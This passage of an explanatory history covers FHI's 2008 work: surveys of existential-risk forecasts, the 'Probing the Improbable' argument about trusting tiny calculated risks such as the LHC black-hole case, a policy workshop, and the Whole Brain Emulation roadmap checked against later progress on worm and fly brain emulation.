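More careful surveys have asked about AI in particular. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The figure from the Oxford survey was 5%.

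The months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer, and their record since then does not show which to believe. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the groups were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, and the experts 24.6%. That is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' very low figure for extinction, but they could have misjudged the speed of progress and still be right about extinction.

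People who go to an event about a danger tend to fear it already, which was a weakness of the Oxford survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The paper also reports that when the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%.

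The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in May and June 2026. They put the chance of AI leading to a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These dates are much nearer than 2100, and a catastrophe need not kill everyone, so the figures do not show whether experts have become more or less worried than the Oxford participants were.

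### When the calculation may be wrong

Figures that scientists have calculated carefully are easier to trust than the survey's answers, which were clearly not measurements. On the last day of the conference, Ord explained why people should still be careful with calculated figures. He was presenting *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which he wrote with his FHI colleagues Hillerbrand and Sandberg.

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

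P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". The report provides only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. Ord and his colleagues supposed that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The sum is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

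or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million.

The correction matters only when the calculated probability is tiny. If a report puts a risk at 10%, a small chance of error barely changes that estimate. With ordinary probabilities, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but when the figure is almost zero, the true risk can hardly be any lower.

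Serious mistakes are not especially rare. The three authors cite a study of medical research which estimated that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do. They describe three places where an error can enter:

- **The theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
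- **The model.** In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **The calculation.** Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic, but not thousands of times better.

The paper acknowledges that its argument also applies to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be accepted, the remaining 10% chance raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

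### The collider

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on. Some people feared it would create black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth, and opponents had sued to stop it.

The paper considered how safe the LHC would have to be. With about 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth amounted to 6,500 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the physics, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper described it as too bold to assume this without further argument, and called for people from outside physics to help with the assessment.

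They had an example of an accepted safety argument that had failed. An earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, ran for five years on the basis of a report that had overlooked the survivors' bias discussed in Ćirković's chapter. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found the gap in 2005, repaired the argument, and still got a risk below one in a trillion a year. The episode supports the claim that experts miss things, but it also shows that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger.

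In June, CERN's physicists had published their case that the LHC was safe. It rested mainly on an argument Hut and Rees had used in 1983, based on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth alone had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

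There is a gap in this argument too, because anything a cosmic ray creates is moving very fast and might fly straight through the planet, while something made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Michelangelo Mangano of CERN and Steven Giddings, an American physicist, had therefore examined black holes separately, in three steps:

1. Physicists expect any black hole this small to decay almost at once.
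2. If it did not, it would normally carry an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, and both are still here.
3. If black holes were somehow both stable and uncharged, cosmic rays would also have made them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Any that could grow quickly in the Earth would have destroyed these stars.

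In *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, the physicist Michael Peskin (2008) explained that a black hole that took thousands of years to consume the Earth would consume a white dwarf about ten thousand times faster, yet astronomers know of many white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Peskin added that his well-informed colleagues were all planning sabbaticals in Geneva and that none were moving to Melbourne.

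Ord and his colleagues praised this structure because each argument offers protection if the one before it fails. If three independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. These three are not fully independent, because the same two physicists worked through all of them, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

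Mangano, who had spoken at the conference on the Friday, objected to Ord's talk. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he said, according to *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* by Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent. Ord replied that the method was only for experiments that might threaten humanity's survival, but he could not name another when Bailey asked. Bailey first reported Ord's estimate of the chance of disaster as one in 1,000, then printed a correction. Ord had put it between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

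The paper has a better reply to Mangano. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for a collider, because physicists had described ways it might do harm, even if only to rule them out, and nobody had described how leaving it switched off might do harm.

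The formula is hard to dispute, and the philosophers were right about how people should read extremely small probabilities offered as reassurance. Mangano had mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in his talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that uses Ord's argument. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like that. But Ord's estimate depends on the chance of disaster if the safety case is wrong, and he and his colleagues admitted that nobody has much idea what that is. Most mistakes in a paper about black holes would leave the Earth safe, and the physicists had the better case on the collider.

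Mangano still disagreed in a later set of slides, *Black Holes at the LHC*, where he called proposals for reducing the risks of particle physics useless or irresponsible and then summarised the FHI paper. According to Sandberg, nobody at the conference had taken physics disasters seriously. The LHC started up in September 2008 and has run for years without harm. Anyone alive to look would see that safe record however large the risk had been, but physicists have also searched the LHC's collisions for microscopic black holes and found none.

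### The policy workshop

On Monday 21 July, the day after the conference ended, 28 people met at the James Martin 21st Century School to discuss what governments should do. Tickell chaired the meeting, which his Policy Foresight Programme ran together with FHI. Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists the participants. Most were academics or campaigners, many of whom had been at the conference, and only two were British government officials. They made six recommendations to the government:

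- fund more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in 10 to 50 years
- do more internationally to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium
- plan for several catastrophes at once, and for a breakdown of civil order
- use new climate and water laws to make investment in adaptation less risky
- assess risks with better forecasting methods, such as prediction markets and teams that try to prove each other wrong
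- promote an international process for assessing and regulating biotechnology that could help people make weapons

AI is missing from the list, although it tied for first among the extinction risks in the survey. Yudkowsky attended but did not give a talk.

The most specific advice concerned highly enriched uranium. William Potter, an expert on nuclear proliferation, said the world had about 1,700 tonnes of it. Terrorists would need this material for the simplest kind of nuclear bomb, while nearly all civilian users could switch to less enriched uranium. He called Britain "unacceptably silent" on the subject. He added that the penalty for smuggling weapons-grade material was lighter than for drunk driving in most countries.

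John Tesh of the Cabinet Office, one of the two officials, described the National Risk Register, a public guide to the emergencies Britain might face in the next five years. One participant objected that some of the greatest risks might be more than 15 years away and that societies needed to start preparing now. Tesh answered that his office could look further ahead, but that five years gave it enough time to anticipate most common risks.

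It is hard to trace any government action to the workshop. Martin's School published the record on 29 August (Oxford Martin School, *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks report published*, 2008). The government had planned to publish the Risk Register that month, but Tesh's office had prepared it before the workshop, and the climate bill was already under way.

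## The whole brain emulation roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), FHI's other large publication that year, examines what it would take to scan a particular human brain and run a working copy of it in software. The 130-page report, FHI's Technical Report 2008-3, grew out of a workshop the institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The participants included Hanson, Ord and Kenneth Hayworth, who was developing a machine for slicing brain tissue. They discussed whether and how a brain could be emulated, and left ethics, personal identity and economics to later meetings.

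### Copying without understanding

The roadmap defines a simulation as reproducing a system's outward results, and an emulation as also reproducing the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a program that emulates an old computer copies what the processor and memory do with each bit but does not model the currents inside the chips.

Sandberg and Bostrom define three increasingly demanding kinds of emulation. A brain emulation models the states and activity of a brain in fine detail. A mind emulation is accurate enough to produce the experiences of a mind, and a person emulation reproduces the mind of one particular person. They mostly avoid the question of consciousness and concentrate on goals that researchers could test for, such as an emulation that keeps most of the memories and skills of the original brain.

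The roadmap's central hypothesis is that nobody needs to understand the whole brain to emulate it. A complete description of its small parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment would be enough. For example, if the brain combines the colour and shape of an object by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm, a correct model of the neurons would produce that rhythm even if its builders didn't know about it.

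Whole brain emulation depends on there being a level of detail below which the brain's finer workings can be ignored, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without following every atom, but they can't do the same for a turbulent fluid, because small swirls keep affecting large ones. If the brain resembles the fluid, emulation is probably infeasible.

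To avoid vague claims about an untested technology, "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" follows a rule that the computer scientist Nick Szabo calls "falsifiable design". Anyone who proposes such a technology should list its untested assumptions and describe experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. The roadmap names its assumptions, including scale separation, and rates a dozen complications by how likely they are to matter and how much trouble they would cause.

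### From tissue to software

The roadmap's method has five parts.

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. This destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a living one would be much harder.
2. **Interpretation.** Software lines up the images, traces each neuron, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimates how strong each one is. In 2008 people did most of the tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre.
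3. **Neural simulation.** A computer applies the rules for how neurons fire and how synapses change with experience. Without those changes, the emulation could form no lasting memories.
4. **Body and environment.** The emulation needs something to sense and move. The roadmap suggests that video game technology would do for early tests.
5. **Validation.** Researchers check every stage against known cases. They could train an animal before scanning it, for example, and see whether the emulation remembers the training.

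Sandberg and Bostrom worried most about interpreting the images. Electron microscopes show the shapes of synapses, but two synapses that look the same may behave differently. Some, for example, are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, yet they look just like active ones.

The workshop's participants agreed that scanning would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide. Each volume element, or voxel, is then 1,250 cubic nanometres. A brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 × 10²⁴ cubic nanometres, so the scan has

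1.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1,250 ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels.

(The roadmap gives 1.4 × 10²¹ elsewhere, which looks like a mistake.) An electron microscope of the time recorded about a million voxels a second and would have needed 35 million years to scan the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected microscopes with 1,000 beams, each working at that speed, within about ten years. If 1,000 such microscopes scanned only the most intricate tenth of the brain at full resolution, they could finish in under four years.

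### Eleven levels of detail

Fiala, a neuroscientist at the workshop, proposed a scale of levels for modeling a brain. For most of these levels, the roadmap estimates the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed and gives an earlier and a later date for when a million dollars would first buy it. The earlier date assumes that computing gets cheaper as fast as it had for supercomputers, tenfold every 3.7 years. The later date assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers, tenfold every 6.4 years.

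| Level | What the model adds | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high-level information processing | no estimate | – |
| 2 | connections between brain regions | no estimate | – |
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4 | individual neurons and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | voltages and currents along each neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
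| 6 | concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| 7 | proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 to 2093 |
| 8 | the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 to 2100 |
| 9 | where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 to 2119 |
| 10 | single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |
| 11 | quantum effects | no estimate | – |

In an informal poll, most participants thought that something between levels 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades sooner. On the slower trend, only a project with a billion dollars to spend on computing would reach level 5 before 2050.

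The figure for level 5 seems to be ten times too high. The roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, which are short stretches of neuron with a single voltage, and 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which gives 10²¹ operations a second. Correcting the figure would bring the dates forward by only four to six years. The choice of level affects them far more.

The early dates can now be checked. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is a 2026 forum memo whose author worked out many of the estimates with an AI model's help. It puts the relevant speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip, at 67 trillion operations a second. At that speed, Level 4 would take about 15,000 H100s. They have sold for tens of thousands of dollars each, so the total would be hundreds of millions of dollars. The faster forecast, a million dollars in 2019, was badly wrong. The slower one implied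 that a billion dollars would be enough by 2023, which was about right for processing power alone.

### The worm

Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, although it looks like an easy first test of the hypothesis. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and his colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they traced neurons across printed images with coloured pens. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate. The lack of a faithful worm emulation forty years after the map makes it hard to see why emulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain should be possible.

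Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reply in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers had the wiring but almost none of the other data they needed. White's map combined parts of five animals. It does not show how strongly a neuron responds to a signal, and the cells are so small that few laboratories have measured this directly. Scientists did not use light to switch the worm's neurons on and off until 2005. Even the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons at once. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to borrow many of its values from other species.

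The roadmap supports this defence. It had already noted that electrical measurements were missing, and its hypothesis requires a complete description of the parts, and a wiring diagram is only one piece of that description. Work on the worm has therefore not refuted the hypothesis, because nobody has yet met its conditions.

Research on the worm has shown that the conditions are harder to meet than the roadmap suggested. In 2023 researchers stimulated the worm's neurons and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. They often could not predict the signals' routes from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small proteins that can serve as these chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought it "very likely" that an emulation would need signalling chemicals not yet discovered, but rated this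 a minor difficulty.

The defence also has a weakness. Anyone can blame a failed model on missing data, so no failure would count against the hypothesis, which Szabo's rule was meant to prevent. A fair test would be to record and stimulate nearly every neuron in a worm, build a model from the results, and see whether it predicts how the animal reacts to something new. If it didn't, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this kind of work on worms, young zebrafish and flies before anyone spends heavily on mammals.

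A 2024 worm model called BAAIWorm crawls in a realistic zigzag and responds to simple sensations. But its synapses have fixed strengths, so it cannot learn, and it is not a copy of any individual worm.

### Flies, mice and people

The roadmap's milestones are, in order, emulations of a simple organism such as a worm, an invertebrate that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and a human. Nobody has reached the first milestone, but brain mapping has advanced much further than emulation.

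| Animal | Mapping so far |
|---|---|
| Worm | about ten animals mapped |
| Fruit fly | a complete female brain, and a complete male brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain |

The research centre HHMI Janelia, Google and other partners made the male fly's map, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Software now does most of the tracing of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish.

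Mapping a mammal's brain is still expensive. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, as Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Better software has since made the corrections much cheaper, at least for small blocks of tissue.

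Microscopes have improved less than Sandberg and Bostrom hoped. They hoped for a billion voxels a second by about 2018, but the best multi-beam machines manage 100 to 200 million, according to the 2026 memo. At present speeds, imaging a human brain would take one machine 190,000 years and cost around $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue with a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. According to the memo, this could bring the cost down to about $4 billion, but only if engineers can combine the best tissue preparation with much faster microscopes.

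Recording living brains is even harder. No one has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and doing so in mammals may remain impossible for a long time. Researchers would have to infer how a dead brain's neurons behaved from its structure, and they don't yet know how to do that.

Computing is now a smaller obstacle than the roadmap predicted. Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing power to be one of the main limits on large emulations. A single modern chip can simulate an insect's whole nervous system, and for larger brains the difficulty is storing all the synapses and moving data between chips. The 2025 report's estimate for a human brain with five compartments per neuron is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 200,000 H100s. The memo's estimate is lower, between 10,000 and 40,000, mainly because it skips idle synapses. Nobody knows whether five compartments are enough.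 The roadmap had allowed about 10,000 per neuron, which would take about 15 million H100s even after the correction above.

### The uploaded fly

In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly controlled by a model of a fly's brain. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, the company's chief executive then appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts. A few days later the company described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

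Two participants in the 2007 workshop were among the company's advisers. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hayworth said he had told Eon not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence", and that Hanson reposted the comment.

An experiment published in August shows why a convincing video is poor evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body through an artificial neural network, which they trained to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs. The trained network had learned to produce the walking, and the worm's wiring explained nothing about it. A reviewer interpreted the paper as mainly a response to Eon.

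The release of the male fly's map led to another round of videos in September that seemed to show fly brains playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on a single piece of music and made little use of what it saw.

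The roadmap's definitions settle most of these cases. An emulation must behave as the animal does and for the same internal reasons, while a model that matches only the outward behaviour is a simulation. The definitions do not specify how close the match must be, and Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field still has no standard tests. Carboncopies wants agreed criteria for success and hosts a group preparing a new edition of the roadmap.

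### A clearer measure than AI?

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". This was reasonable in 2008, because researchers could count neurons mapped and operations per second, but nobody could say how many insights separated the programs of the time from human intelligence.

AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. It now has hundreds of tests, though people still disagree about what would count as success. Emulation's goal is easy to state, but there is no accepted way to tell whether a model has reached it. The roadmap could extrapolate measures such as computing power, but these turned out to be poor guides to the hardest part, which is learning how neurons behave and change.

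Schons has said that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The report he helped to write distinguishes them from emulations with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If it were asked about a childhood event that is not in the diary, it would probably invent a memory, while a true emulation would either remember the event or not.

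### Would emulation be safer?

FHI's researchers later debated whether the world would be safer if emulation came before other kinds of advanced AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave several reasons to think it might be. An emulation would start with human motives, people would have a better idea of what to expect from it, and the change might come more slowly.

He also saw two dangers. The first was that emulation research might teach engineers just enough about the brain to build an AI that used some of its methods but had none of its motives. The roadmap had already mentioned that simulated brain circuits could help AI. The second was that even if emulations came first, someone might later build a more powerful artificial mind, so humanity would have to survive two transitions instead of one.

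The speed of the change might depend on which technology was ready last. If computers were the bottleneck, the roadmap says, people would see emulated animals of growing complexity and have time to prepare. If neuroscience came last, powerful enough computers would already exist, and human emulations could arrive suddenly. Peter Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that emulation would probably be safer if it came early, while slow computers still limited its effects.

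The Foresight Institute, an American technology nonprofit, held a follow-up workshop in Oxford in 2023, when rapid progress in AI had made timing the main issue. The 2026 memo concludes that emulation is very unlikely to arrive before human-level AI, which its author expects within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The author thinks even a superintelligent AI would need about a year to produce a human emulation, because tissue takes time to prepare and researchers would want to test the method on mice. If emulations existed by the end of 2027, 1% of the world's AI chips could run only about 50 of them.

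The memo also weakens both sides of the older debate. It estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would speed up AI by only about a day, so the danger of helping AI by accident looks small. But the hope that emulations would keep human motives depends on getting the brain's learning rules right. Scientists understand these rules, which involve hormones, sleep and gene activity, much less well than how a neuron fires. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might begin as a faithful copy of a trustworthy person and then change, as people sometimes do after years of taking a drug.
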